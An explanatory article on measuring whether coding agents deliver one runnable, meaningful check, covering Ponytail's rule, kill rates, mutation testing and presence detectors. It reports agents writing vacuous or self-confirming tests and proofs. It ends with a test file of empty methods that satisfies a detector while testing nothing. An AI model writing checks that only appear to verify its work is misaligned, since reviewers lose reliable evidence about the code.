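# Whether AI models supply one runnable, meaningful check with their code, and how to measure it

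## The rule of one runnable check

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes and edits software, runs commands and reads their output. Developers steer these agents with standing instructions, usually in a text file that the agent loads at the start of a session. Some of these files now require one small test with any code that contains real logic. Checking whether an agent met this requirement takes more work than writing it, because a test can exist without testing anything, and even a decent test can pass when the code is wrong.

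### A test in two lines

The first line below is a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers (the middle value when the numbers are sorted). The second line checks it.

```python
def median(xs): return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
```

The second line is about the smallest possible unit test. It runs one piece of a program on a known input and compares the result with an expected one. The keyword `assert` introduces an assertion, a condition that Python evaluates when it reaches it. If the condition holds, the program carries on; otherwise, Python raises an error and the program normally stops. Every program that stops returns an exit code to the operating system, where zero means success and any other number means failure. A failed assertion like this one produces a 1, so a script or a build server can run the file and check the exit code without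 having to parse its output.

The 2 on the right-hand side is the oracle, the testing term for whatever provides the expected result. Somebody worked out by hand that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2, and the check is worthless if they got that wrong. The choice of input matters just as much. Because [3, 1, 2] is out of order, a version of the function that doesn't sort returns 1 and fails, but it would pass with [1, 2, 3]. A version that computes the average still passes with [3, 1, 2], because the average is also 2.

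The function as printed is wrong. The median of an even-length list is the mean of its two middle values, so [1, 2, 3, 4] should give 2.5, but this code gives 3, and the file still exits with 0.

A *runnable check* is any test file or self-check that comes with the code, runs, and reports success or failure. These two lines qualify.

### What the rule requires

The clearest statement of the rule is in Ponytail, an open-source "skill" (a file of instructions for coding agents) that tells the agent to behave like a lazy senior developer. According to InfoQ's *Ponytail Agent Skill Corrects Its Own Benchmark After Contributor Challenge*, it came out on 12 June 2026 and collected over 82,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, despite a dispute about its early benchmark, which the author then rebuilt. Nearly all of the file is aimed at getting the agent to write less code. Before writing anything,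 the agent considers, in order, whether it can skip the feature, use the standard library, use what the platform already offers, use a dependency the project already has, or write just one line. The governing principle is YAGNI ("you aren't gonna need it").

An agent that followed all this would presumably skip the tests too. Ponytail's *v4.0.0* release note introduced an exception called "One runnable check". The same release stopped the project's review command, which then looked only for code to delete, from flagging the minimal check as bloat.

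The full version 4 file calls for one runnable check wherever the agent writes non-trivial logic, and describes that check as "the smallest thing that fails if the logic breaks". Logic is non-trivial if it contains a branch (an `if`), a loop, a parser (code that turns text into structured data) or a path that handles money or security. The check can be a self-check built from assertions, either in a function called `demo()` or in the part of a Python file that runs only when somebody executes the file directly. Alternatively, it can be one small test file with a name like `test_median.py`. Unless the user asks, the agent should not add testing frameworks, fixtures (set-up code or prepared data that tests rely on) or a suite of tests for each function. Trivial one-liners need no check, because "YAGNI applies to tests too".

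For the median function, the first form would look like this:

```python
def demo():
    assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
    assert median([9, 1, 2]) == 2

if __name__ == "__main__":
    demo()
```

One check can evidently contain several assertions. The wording would allow five in `demo()`, and the second assertion here already catches the version that computes an average. Without the last two lines, Python would define `demo()`, never call it, and exit with 0 having checked nothing. Similarly, if a test file contains only bare test functions, running it directly with Python defines them but doesn't call them. A runner such as pytest is needed to find and call them. The wording leaves open whether pytest counts as a forbidden framework, but the sensible reading is probably that the agent shouldn't add a framework to a project that lacks one.

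Because the rule applies to the code as the agent wrote it, a bug that consists of a missing branch can exempt the code from needing a check. The faulty median function is a one-liner with no visible branch or loop, so the rule, read literally, doesn't require a check for it. A correct version that handles lists of even length by hand would need a branch, and therefore a check.

The natural statistic is the presence rate, the share of tasks needing a check on which the model supplied one that runs. Measuring it requires deciding which tasks need a check, and Ponytail's own files differ on this. Alongside the full skill, Ponytail has a compact rule file for agents that read only such a file. The compact text, which circulates in repackaged copies such as dangtrungan's *opencode-ponytail* (2026), keeps the demand for one runnable check and the exemption for one-liners but drops the list of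 what counts as non-trivial. An agent working from the compact text has to judge for itself what is non-trivial, so an evaluator who uses the longer list is applying a rule the agent never received.

### How the wording changed

Version 4.4.0 made the rule more prominent. It was released in response to a report from a user who had kept Ponytail on throughout a nine-phase rewrite of a real system, from the desktop app to the microcontroller firmware. Among other changes, it gave the rule a headline, "lazy code without its check is unfinished".

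Version 5 rewrote the whole file, and dietrichgebert's own package, *@dietrichgebert/ponytail* (2026), had reached version 5.3.3 by 29 October. A registry copy of Ponytail from early November still has the headline, followed by a shorter rule. Under that rule, new non-trivial logic leaves "one small test or an assert-based self-check", and trivial changes need none.

Some of the edits widen the rule and some narrow it. The list of what counts as non-trivial now includes "a whole new script or app", so a new ten-line script with no branches would need a check. But the logic must be *new*, so an agent that edits an existing loop could argue that it needn't leave a check, though it must still update any tests its change breaks. The exemption now covers trivial changes instead of trivial one-liners, which seems better, since a dense one-line expression isn't trivial just because it's short. The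 edits also remove the explicit ban on frameworks, fixtures and per-function suites.

The biggest loss in the November wording is version 4's statement that the check must fail when the code is broken. The new wording asks only for a small test, and a file containing nothing but `assert True` literally meets that description. The change probably doesn't mean the author stopped caring whether tests catch bugs, since the project's own version 5 benchmark counts how many planted bugs the agents' tests catch. But an evaluator who wants to apply the stronger standard can no longer cite the current text for it. Ponytail is also copied as a file into other people's repositories, where the old wording stays until somebody replaces it, so anyone who tests an agent "with Ponytail" needs to record which text the agent had.

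### Why one check, and what it costs

The main reason to ask for only one check is that every test adds expense and work. The developer pays for the output and has to read it, and someone must update the test each time the code's behaviour changes on purpose. A suite for each function can easily be longer than the functions themselves. In a file whose other rules call for the shortest working change, one check is about the largest exception that doesn't undermine those rules.

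One test aimed at the likely failure is also worth more than ten that aren't. In *Smallest Trustworthy Verification*, a short guideline for agents, joshka warns that an agent may skip verification or run something broad and resource-intensive that never tests for the likely failure. Either way, the reviewer doesn't know whether the change works. joshka recommends the smallest check that could catch the failure this particular change might introduce, widened only when the change reaches shared code or something users see. The guideline is about which check to run, which may be a type checker or a formatter, whereas Ponytail's rule is about a check that stays with the code, but the same reasoning applies to both.

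Some evidence suggests that writing more tests doesn't by itself help much. In *agentic testing*, a September 2026 experiment, Luu had agents implement Zstd, a data-compression format, and graded the results with hidden tests. Some agents got no advice on testing, while others got a line such as "Use test-driven development", which means writing the tests before the code. The agents told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests and did worse on the hidden ones. Luu warns against reading much into the ranking of the techniques, and no condition asked for exactly one check, so the experiment doesn't vindicate Ponytail's rule. It does weaken the assumption that one check is an inferior substitute for a test suite that would have been adequate.

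Even one check adds code, and on a very small task the check can be larger than the code it tests. In *Does writing less code cost you quality?*, kuldeepb19 gave the same agent twelve building tasks with and without Ponytail. With Ponytail, the agent wrote roughly half as much code overall. The exception was a trivial health-check service, a program that does little more than report that it is running, where the one-check rule led the agent to add a second test file. Arguably the task fell under the exemption and the agent applied the rule too eagerly.

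A developer who relies on one check gives up test coverage and help locating failures. An ordinary function with three independent `if` statements has eight possible combinations of outcomes, and one assertion exercises only one of them, so the check can still pass after a later change breaks another. A failing check shows only that something in the program is broken, whereas a test suite for each function would show which function.

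More troubling, "the smallest thing that fails if the logic breaks" requires knowing how the logic is likely to break. The agent choosing the test case also wrote the code, and if it had seen the even-length problem in the median function, it would presumably have fixed it. Writing the check after the code helps somewhat. Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, suggests that tests written before the code tend to miss the hard cases because nobody yet knows what will be hard, while someone looking at the code can see which parts are obviously right and which aren't. Ponytail's check comes with finished code, so the agent has that advantage, but it also has the code's mistakes in view when it decides what the right answer should be. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

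### Presence, strength and correctness

Someone evaluating an agent under this rule can ask whether it delivered a check that runs (presence), whether that check would fail if the code were wrong (strength), and whether the code is right (correctness). People often answer one of these questions with evidence for another. The table uses the median function to show how much the answers can differ. "Middle element" is the faulty one-liner from above, and `statistics.median` is the correct function from Python's standard library.

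| Code | Check | Exit code | Is the code right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle element | `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` | 0 | no |
| middle element | `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` | 0 | no |
| `statistics.median` | none | nothing to run | yes |
| `statistics.median` | `assert True` | 0 | yes |
| `statistics.median` | `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` | 1 | yes |

The second and last rows contain the same check. Its oracle has the same mistake as the faulty code, so the check passes on the faulty program and fails on the correct one.

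Real agents produce the same patterns in less obvious forms. Luu's Zstd experiment has the clearest example of tests that were present but weak. Part of the format splits compressed data into four streams, with a small table recording where each begins. Agents with no testing advice wrote a test for that table in 89 of 160 runs, and so did agents told to use Verus, a tool for proving that code meets a specification. The two groups would score the same on a measure of presence, but the Verus group did much worse on this feature. Its tests more often had wrong expected results written into them, or used four identical streams, which give the same output even if the program mixes them up.

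Measuring how much code a test runs doesn't close this gap. The median check runs every line of the function, which is 100% coverage, but misses the bug. The security firm Trail of Bits writes in *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) that coverage "measures execution, not verification". Its example is a flaw in Arkis, a financial protocol, that would have let attackers drain funds. Coverage figures had not revealed the flaw. The firm found it by mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them. The project's own figures for version 5 of Ponytail show a similar gap: 98% of risky logic came with a test, but the agents' tests caught 66% of injected bugs.

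A strong check can catch many mistakes and still miss the one that the agent made. Zstd programs have to reverse a stream of bits, and Luu found that agents often forgot to. Some of the agents' tests used palindromic data, which reads the same in both directions. Such a test can catch plausible faults like a dropped bit, a wrong length or a garbled value, but it will still pass on a program that never reverses anything.

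Correctness doesn't determine the other two either. Code can be correct without a check, like the library function in the table, for which the rule wouldn't require one. It can also be correct and come with a check that proves nothing. Several of the Verus agents' proofs only concluded conditions they had already assumed, so they would have passed whatever the Zstd code did. High scores on the hidden tests would not have shown whether those proofs were meaningful, and the proofs would not have protected anyone who changed the code later.

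## What makes a single check meaningful

A good check passes on correct code and fails on incorrect code. An evaluator can measure both by running the check on programs known to be correct or incorrect and counting the results. One small function is enough to show how this works and where the counts can be misleading.

### Splitting a bill

The function `split_bill(total_cents, people)` divides a restaurant bill. It returns one share per person in whole cents. The shares must sum to the total, and no two of them may differ by more than one cent. This version is correct:

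```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    shares = [total_cents // people] * people
    for i in range(total_cents % people):
        shares[i] += 1
    return shares
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down, and `%` gives the remainder. With 101 cents and three people, each person's share starts at 33 cents, and the loop adds one of the two leftover cents to each of the first two shares.

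Each faulty version below differs from the correct one by one small edit. The last three columns show the results for three bills, each split among three people.

| Version | Edit | 90 cents | 100 cents | 101 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | none | [30, 30, 30] | [34, 33, 33] | [34, 34, 33] |
| remainder dropped | `+= 1` becomes `+= 0` | [30, 30, 30] | [33, 33, 33] | [33, 33, 33] |
| whole remainder to the first person | `shares[i]` becomes `shares[0]` | [30, 30, 30] | [34, 33, 33] | [35, 33, 33] |
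| float division | `//` becomes `/` | [30.0, 30.0, 30.0] | fractions of a cent | fractions of a cent |
| one extra cent handed out | `% people` becomes `% people + 1` | [31, 30, 30] | [34, 34, 33] | [34, 34, 34] |

A version that gives the whole remainder to the first person fails only when two or more cents are left over, because giving that person a single leftover cent is correct. A test can't detect float division on a bill that divides evenly, because Python treats 30.0 and 30 as equal.

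### Validity and kill rate

The *validity* of a check, v, is the share of a set of correct programs that pass it. Its *kill rate*, k, is the share of a set of faulty programs that fail it. With one check and one reference solution (an implementation that the evaluator holds to be correct), v is either 1 or 0. It can be a fraction when the evaluator averages over many checks or accepts several different solutions as correct.

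| Check | On correct code | Faulty versions killed |
|---|---|---|
| `assert True` | passes | 0 of 4 |
| `assert len(split_bill(100, 3)) > 0` | passes | 0 of 4 |
| `assert split_bill(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]` | passes | 1 of 4 |
| `assert split_bill(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]` | passes | 3 of 4 |
| `assert split_bill(101, 3) == [34, 34, 33]` | passes | 4 of 4 |
| `assert split_bill(100, 3) == [33, 33, 33]` | fails | invalid |

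The checks for 90, 100 and 101 cents have the same form and length and differ only in their input. All three run every line that matters, except that the 90-cent check never enters the loop. Someone who picks 90 because it makes the arithmetic easy has picked the only one of the three inputs that fails to reveal most of the faults.

The check that expects [33, 33, 33] is self-confirming when it comes with the code that drops the remainder, because its oracle repeats the code's mistake, like the median check that expected 3. It fails on the other three faulty versions and on correct code, so it would get a kill count of three if nobody ran it on correct code first. A kill rate therefore means little unless the check passes on correct code.

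Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, describe a real bug in a Java text library. A function that compares the contents of two pieces of text returned false whenever the two had different internal types. When the researchers gave a language model the buggy function and asked for tests, it wrote one asserting that "abc" and "abc" were unequal. Given the repaired function, the same model asserted that they were equal.

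*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) runs every generated test on the unmodified correct code, discards those that fail, and scores the rest by the faults they catch. The paper calls this procedure a "partial oracle". It is partial because a test can pass on one correct program and still assert something the specification doesn't require.

The bill example has this problem too. Nothing in the specification determines who pays the extra cents, so a program returning [33, 34, 34] for 101 cents is also correct, and the strongest check in the table fails on it. A check can test the stated properties instead:

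```python
shares = split_bill(101, 3)
assert len(shares) == 3
assert sum(shares) == 101
assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

This also catches all four faulty versions, and it passes no matter who pays the extra cents. It doesn't test that the shares are whole numbers, though, so it could miss a program that returned three equal fractions. An agent's check only has to agree with the code it came with, so it can use an exact list. An evaluator who wants to run the same check against a separate reference solution should specify the order in the task description, or some good checks will count as invalid.

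### Checks that cannot fail

A test detects a fault only if it runs the faulty code and its oracle catches the bad result, as *How do assertions impact coverage based test suite reduction* states the condition. Vacuous checks break one half of it or the other. These five forms all pass on every faulty version of `split_bill`:

| Form | Example | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| constant assertion | `assert (split_bill(101, 3) == [34, 34, 33], "wrong shares")` | the outer brackets make a pair of values, which Python always counts as true |
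| echoed input | `total = 101; split_bill(total, 3); assert total == 101` | the assertion concerns the input and ignores the result |
| assertion never reached | `for total, shares in []: assert split_bill(total, 3) == shares` | the list of cases is empty, so the loop body never runs |
| mocked function | `split_bill = Mock(return_value=[34, 34, 33])`, followed by `assert split_bill(101, 3) == [34, 34, 33]` | a stand-in supplies the expected answer |
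| printing without asserting | `print(split_bill(101, 3))` | no code compares the output with anything |

The constant assertion is easy to miss because it contains the right comparison. Without the outer brackets, it would be the strongest check in the earlier table. Linters, programs that inspect source code for likely mistakes without running it, can detect this mistake from its form alone, for example with Astral's *assert-tuple (F631)* rule.

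Echoed inputs are harder to find automatically because the assertion contains a variable. Sarj's *trivially-true-assertion*, another linter rule, gives the example of a test that creates a user named Ada and then asserts that the user's name is Ada. The suggested fix is to name the user Ada Lovelace and assert that her initials are AL, which the program has to compute. The rule exempts code that visibly converts the values it receives, because an echo could reveal a fault there.

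Experienced programmers also write checks that cannot fail. A December 2025 post on the ploeh blog describes the author's 53rd test for an existing piece of Haskell code. It was meant to check that the second part of a result was still empty, but the assertion named the original input, which started empty and couldn't change. The author caught the mistake because the test passed before the author had written the code needed to pass it. After more than twenty years of writing tests first, the author still sees a new test pass unexpectedly once or twice in a week of intensive coding. An agent that writes its check after the code gets no such warning unless it breaks the code on purpose and reruns the check.

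The best-documented problem here is assertions that never run. In *Rotten Green Tests*, Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) examined 19,905 tests from mature projects in Pharo, a programming language, and found 294 passing tests (about 1.5%) with assertions that never ran. Some had been there for at least five years. Their tool, DrTest, inspects the source code and records which calls happen when the test runs. It raises some false alarms, for instance when a test deliberately skips an assertion under certain conditions. *RTj* (2019) reports 427 such tests in 26 open-source Java projects. In *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python*, Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues (2021) also found them in Python, along with real bugs that the tests had hidden in the Pharo and Python projects.

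The low rate in Pharo doesn't measure how often coding agents write such tests, but the studies show why an exit code of zero can mislead. *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) points out that test runners commonly assume a test passed if it didn't report a failure. Similarly, a file that defines `demo()` but never calls it can exit with zero without checking anything.

A mock is a stand-in object that returns whatever the test's author tells it to return. A test of a payment form, for example, can legitimately replace the bank's server with a mock so that no money moves. But if the mock replaces the function that the test is meant to check, the test can pass whatever that function contains. Texarkanine's *Vacuous Assertion*, an entry in a catalogue of testing mistakes, distinguishes this from a related case in which the test runs the real code but would also pass if that code did nothing.

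Printing is the mildest of the five. A developer who reads [34, 34, 33] on the screen can act as the oracle and judge whether it's right, though a build server can't. Printing a result does execute the function, so this form isn't vacuous in the strictest sense, but the only failure it can catch by itself is a crash, which produces a failing exit code.

The same is nearly true of the check that the list of shares isn't empty. It would fail on a function that returned an empty list, but accept [0] or three shares of a million cents. Texarkanine suggests asking of such assertions, "what minimal wrong answer would this still accept?", and advises replacing a weak assertion with a strong one instead of adding more weak ones. But if a function's whole job on some input is to do nothing and raise no error, a test that no error occurs is the right test.

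### Mutation testing

Inventing four faulty versions by hand is manageable for one function. Mutation testing automates it:

1. Run the check on the unmodified program. If it fails, stop, because failures on altered copies would mean nothing.
2. Have a tool make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a different constant, a reversed condition or a missing function call. These copies are the mutants.
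3. Run the check on each mutant. If the check fails or the program crashes, the check has killed that mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.
4. Divide the number of kills by the number of mutants that a test could have killed. The result is the mutation score, which is the kill rate on this particular set of faulty programs.

The last step is harder than it seems because some mutants aren't faulty. Suppose the loop in `split_bill` were behind an unnecessary condition, `if total_cents % people > 0`. A tool might change `>` to `>=`. The function would then also reach the loop when the remainder is zero, but the loop would run zero times, so the function would return the same shares as before for every bill. This is an *equivalent mutant*, and no test can kill it. If it were counted with the four faulty versions, a check that caught every real fault would score 4 out of 5.

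Ideally the tool would leave out equivalent mutants, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used a common shortcut and counted a mutant as equivalent if the project's entire test suite failed to kill it. This classified 0.4% to 35% of the mutants as equivalent, depending on the project. As they acknowledge, the shortcut tends to overestimate the number of equivalent mutants, since some of those mutants were real faults that the developers' tests missed. Leaving equivalent mutants in, by contrast, lowers the score. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) notes that the score can then never reach 100%, which makes adequate tests look doubtful.

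When the code is a single small function, an evaluator can read the surviving mutants. If nobody has read them, the kill rate should be reported as a range. For example, if a check kills four of five mutants and nobody has examined the survivor, the kill rate is between 0.8 and 1.

A mutant can also behave differently from the original and still be correct. Changing `shares[i]` to `shares[-i]` makes Python count backwards from the end of the list, so 101 cents are split into [34, 33, 34], which is also correct. The check that expects [34, 34, 33] still fails, and a tool would record a kill. Counting that kill makes the check look stronger than it is, whereas equivalent mutants make it look weaker.

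Mutants also overlap. One mutant *subsumes* another if at least one test kills it and every test that kills it also kills the other. An exact comparison catches the version that favours the first person only if the bill leaves at least two cents over, and any such bill also exposes the other three faults. That version therefore subsumes the other three. If an evaluator kept only that mutant, the score of the check for 100 cents would drop from 3 out of 4 to 0 out of 1. Both figures are correct, but the 75% kill rate depends heavily on how many easy faults are on the list.

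One remedy is to build mutants around the gaps in a particular test. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a language model the task, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asks for a faulty program that passes those tests but fails a stronger hidden set. For the 100-cent check, the version that favours the first person is such a program. Some generated programs pass both sets of tests and go into a separate category, which can contain harmless changes as well as faults that the hidden tests miss.

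### Coverage and the number of assertions

Because mutation testing means running the tests again for every mutant, developers often measure coverage instead. Inozemtseva and Holmes examined how well coverage works as a substitute. They took the developers' own tests for five large Java projects, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, and randomly drew 31,000 suites of three to thousands of tests. For each suite, they measured coverage and the share of mutants killed.

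When the researchers compared suites of all sizes together, those with higher coverage usually killed more of the mutants in the code they ran. In four of the five projects, the rank correlation was between 0.50 and 0.84, where 1 would mean that coverage and kills ranked the suites identically. But bigger suites tend to have both higher coverage and more kills. When the researchers compared suites of the same size, the correlation fell to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a library for dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, the correlation remained useful on one of the two measures of kills.

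The comparison between suites of equal size is the relevant one for a rule that asks for one check. The smallest suites in the study had three tests, so applying the result to a single check is an extrapolation. `split_bill` makes it plausible, because its checks for 100 and 101 cents run the same lines.

Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, suspected that bigger test suites did better because they contained more assertions. They composed 6,700 suites from the tests of five Java projects. In one experiment, they kept every test but varied how many of its assertions remained, so the suites ran mostly the same code but checked different amounts of it. The correlation between the number of assertions and the mutation score was between 0.93 and 0.98.

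Part of this correlation is built in, so it is a weaker reason to ask agents for more assertions than it appears. Adding an assertion can't undo a kill, so a larger random selection will nearly always do at least as well. The assertions also came from developers, who presumably wrote each one for a purpose. Three assertions that check the shares for 30, 60 and 90 cents together kill only one faulty version of `split_bill`. Similarly, in Zhang and Mesbah's own comparison on JFreeChart, a charting library, suites with 100 assertions from an automatic test generator killed hardly any mutants, and raising the number to 500 didn't change that.

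Their other measure, *assertion coverage*, applies better to a single check. It counts only statements whose results feed into an assertion. Printing the shares for 101 cents runs every line of `split_bill` but has an assertion coverage of zero. When Zhang and Mesbah compared suites with equal assertion coverage, ordinary coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with how many mutants the assertions killed, and in one project it had almost none.

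These results came from tests that people wrote. But in 101,123 tests from 11 language models, Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of tests in a suite and its mutation score. This is probably because each suite tested one function, and a longer suite often meant a more complicated function. In contrast, a larger random selection from a project's whole test collection covers more of the project's code. An evaluator of single checks is in a similar position to Zhao and colleagues, and has little reason to reward length.

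### What a pass is worth

The chance that code with a passing check is correct depends on the check and on how often the agent gets such tasks right.

Let p be the probability that the code is correct before anyone looks at the check. Out of N programs, pN are correct, and the check passes on a share v of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and because the check fails on a share k of those, it passes on the remaining 1 − k. Dividing the correct programs that pass by all the programs that pass gives:

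P(correct given pass) = pv / (pv + (1 − p)(1 − k))

For an agent that is right 70% of the time and writes only valid checks (p = 0.7 and v = 1), 100 programs come out as follows:

| Kill rate k | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | P(correct given pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 22.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 7.5 | 0.90 |

If a check has a kill rate of zero, passing it doesn't change the probability that the code is correct. `assert True` counts toward the agent's presence rate but gives the reader no information about the code. The 90-cent check catches one of the four faulty versions, and a kill rate of 0.25 isn't much better. If the 66% kill rate in Ponytail's own version 5 benchmark held for the agents' own errors, a pass would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.87.

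The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, because a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by v / (1 − k). With v = 1 and k = 0.75, the factor is 4, so odds of 7 to 3 become 28 to 3. The factor exceeds 1 only if v + k is greater than 1. If v + k is less than 1, a pass is evidence against the code. The self-confirming check is the extreme case. No correct program returns [33, 33, 33] for 100 cents, so v is zero and a pass proves that the code is wrong.

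Invalid checks also make a failure less reliable as evidence of a bug. When every check is valid, a failing one proves that the code is wrong. But if v is 0.9, and p and k are still 0.7 and 0.75, then 22.5 wrong programs and 7 correct ones fail out of every 100 programs, so about one failure in four is a false alarm. An agent that trusts its own check would try to repair those seven correct programs.

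### Why the kill rate on mutants may be too high

In the formula, k is the chance that the check fails when the agent's own code is wrong. Evaluators usually measure k on mutants, which contain mistakes introduced by a tool rather than by the agent. For several reasons, k is likely to be lower for the agent's own mistakes.

The most important problem is that the same agent wrote the code and the check. If it overlooks leftover cents when splitting a bill into equal shares, it will probably write the faulty function and also expect [33, 33, 33]. A mutation tool generates its faults separately, so they have no connection with the errors in the check. *Adversarial Test-Hardening* uses rule-based mutants partly to keep the injected faults independent of the models under test. That makes the comparison between tests fair, but it removes the dependence that matters to somebody relying on an agent's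 check. Suppose the check catches 75% of slips but no errors that come from a misunderstanding, and half of the agent's errors come from misunderstandings. The kill rate is then 0.375, and a pass raises the probability that the code is correct from 0.70 to 0.79 instead of 0.90.

There is also a selection effect, because agents commonly run their check and fix the code until it passes. Any error left in the delivered program is then one the check didn't catch, so k is zero for those errors. The check may have helped along the way, but that benefit already shows up as a higher p. An evaluator who measures p on finished code and then applies the formula counts the same benefit twice.

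Mutants are also simpler than most real faults. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests that detect simple faults will probably detect complex ones as well. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes this assumption as foundational. It often holds, but not always. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reports Just and colleagues' breakdown of 357 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java projects. Mutants were coupled to 262 of the faults (73%). Another 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and 63 (18%) had no coupling to mutants.

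Coupling also comes in degrees. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed *probabilistic coupling*, the probability that a test detects a given real fault if it kills a given mutant. Suppose the real fault is that the first person pays the whole remainder, and the mutant drops the remainder. With three people, an exact check kills the mutant if the bill leaves one or two cents over, but reveals the fault only if it leaves two. If both remainders are equally common, the coupling is one half.

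Some mutants are easier to detect than the faults an agent is likely to leave in its code. In the five projects Zhang and Mesbah studied, assertions killed 28% to 73% of the mutants that were killed. The rest were killed because the program crashed, which a test can detect without an assertion. An agent that has run its code even once will usually have seen and fixed any crash on that input, so the remaining faults are disproportionately ones that don't cause a crash.

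The studies of human code don't show how large the overstatement is for a coding agent's own errors. The nearest figure comes from *Assessing Effectiveness of Test Suites* (2024), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues took developers' test suites and removed exactly those tests that revealed a known real fault. A good measure of test strength should fall when that happens. The mutation score fell about 80% of the time, more often than coverage did, but for 49 of the 361 faults none of the measures changed. The measures looked more than 20% better when judged against mutants than against real faults. That figure concerns how well a measure ranks test suites, so it can't be subtracted from k.

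Mutation scores are fairly useful for deciding which of two models writes stronger checks, but much less useful for deciding which of one model's checks to trust. Zhao and colleagues had models write tests for the repaired versions of 318 Java functions and counted how many of the original bugs the tests caught. Across 13 model configurations, the average mutation score correlated with bug detection at 0.86. The correlation was weak among different sets of tests from the same model.

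All of this assumes that the mutants come from correct code. Zhao and colleagues didn't compute mutation scores for tests written from buggy code, because the procedure starts by requiring the tests to pass. Suppose an agent delivers the version of `split_bill` that drops the remainder, and an evaluator makes mutants of it. The evaluator would discard the check that expects [34, 34, 33] for 101 cents, because it catches the bug and so fails. The check that expects [33, 33, 33] for 100 cents repeats the bug, so it would pass, kill mutants and get a score.

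## Detecting whether a check is present

An evaluator can't measure a kill rate without a check to run. With a dozen tasks, a person can look for a check in each delivery, but a benchmark with hundreds of runs needs a program to find them. Every stage of that program can produce a false positive (reporting a check that isn't there) or a false negative (missing one that is).

### Five steps and their errors

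The detector first has to collect the code. A chat model's reply usually has its code in fenced blocks, between lines of three backticks. An agent leaves a changed repository instead, and Git, the version-control program, can list the added and removed lines as a diff. Ponytail's line counter had scored code outside a fence as zero, according to the project's *v4.6.0* release note. A presence detector with that bug would miss a check in an unfenced reply. Similarly, the plain `git diff` command leaves out new files that nobody has added to Git yet. A detector that reads messages as well as files can make the opposite error, by counting a test that an agent showed in its closing message but didn't save.

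JetBrains' *Ponytail Skill for Claude Code* (2026), an independent comparison on 80 paired tasks, shows that line counts can depend heavily on how the code is collected. The test system kept no copy of the finished repository, so JetBrains reconstructed the code from the agent's recorded commands. On seven tasks, the counter found no code from the plain agent and between 51 and 230 lines from the agent with Ponytail. The transcripts showed that the extra files were ordinary work scripts, with names like `edit.py`, although anyone who knew about the one-check rule might have guessed they were tests. The plain agent had piped similar code straight into the Python interpreter, which leaves no file, and the counter did not include it.

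A presence detector should also ignore piped code, since a check that disappears after one run isn't delivered with the code. A detector built on recorded commands would wrongly count a test file that the agent wrote, ran and then deleted, and would miss a test file that one of the agent's scripts generated.

Next, the detector must identify which files or blocks are checks. File names are the easiest clue to use. The pattern `test_*.py` finds most Python test files, but it also matches `test_connection.py`, which might be a tool that customers use to test their network. It misses doctests, which are sample calls with expected results inside a function's documentation that Python can run as tests. Self-check blocks are harder to recognise by form because ordinary programs also start in the part of a file that runs on direct execution.

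Parsing helps with this. Python can turn source code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its statements, and a detector can search the tree for assertions:

```python
import ast

def has_assertion(source):
    return any(isinstance(n, ast.Assert) for n in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)))
```

Unlike a text search, this function ignores the word `assert` in comments. It still returns `True` for a version of `split_bill` that begins with `assert people > 0`, which guards against bad input but doesn't test the result. It returns `False` for a test that uses Python's `unittest` library, where `self.assertEqual(median([3, 1, 2]), 2)` is a method call. A longer list of accepted forms would fix that case, but `if median([3, 1, 2]) != 2: sys.exit(1)` is also a good runnable check and contains no assertion.

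Executing the check shows whether it runs on the evaluator's machine, but a good check can fail to start there because a package it imports is missing. Conversely, a test may run only because the evaluator called it by name. Microsoft (2026) describes new test projects that build and pass on their own but never run in continuous integration, the automatic build and test run that follows each change, because the agent didn't add them to the repository's usual test command. Such a test satisfies Ponytail's wording, but it won't run automatically when someone later edits the code, so whether it counts as present depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

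The detector then reads the exit code, but it shouldn't require a zero. A check that catches a real bug in the delivered code exits with 1, so a detector that accepts only zeros would record a useful check as missing. Python also exits with 1 when an import fails, so the detector has to read the error message to distinguish a failed assertion from a file that stopped before reaching its assertions. Before Python 3.12, the `unittest` runner could also exit with zero when it found no tests.

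Real detectors are often simpler than this. Bob (2026), in *Testing the Tester*, describes one for gptme, a coding agent. The agent receives a calculator module and has to write `test_calculator.py`. The detector requires that the file exist, that the run exit with zero, that there be at least four test methods, that the names of all four operations appear in the file, and that the tests cover division by zero. This file meets the first four requirements:

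```python
import unittest

class TestCalculator(unittest.TestCase):
    def test_add(self): pass
    def test_subtract(self): pass
    def test_multiply(self): pass
    def test_divide(self): pass  # ZeroDivisionError
```

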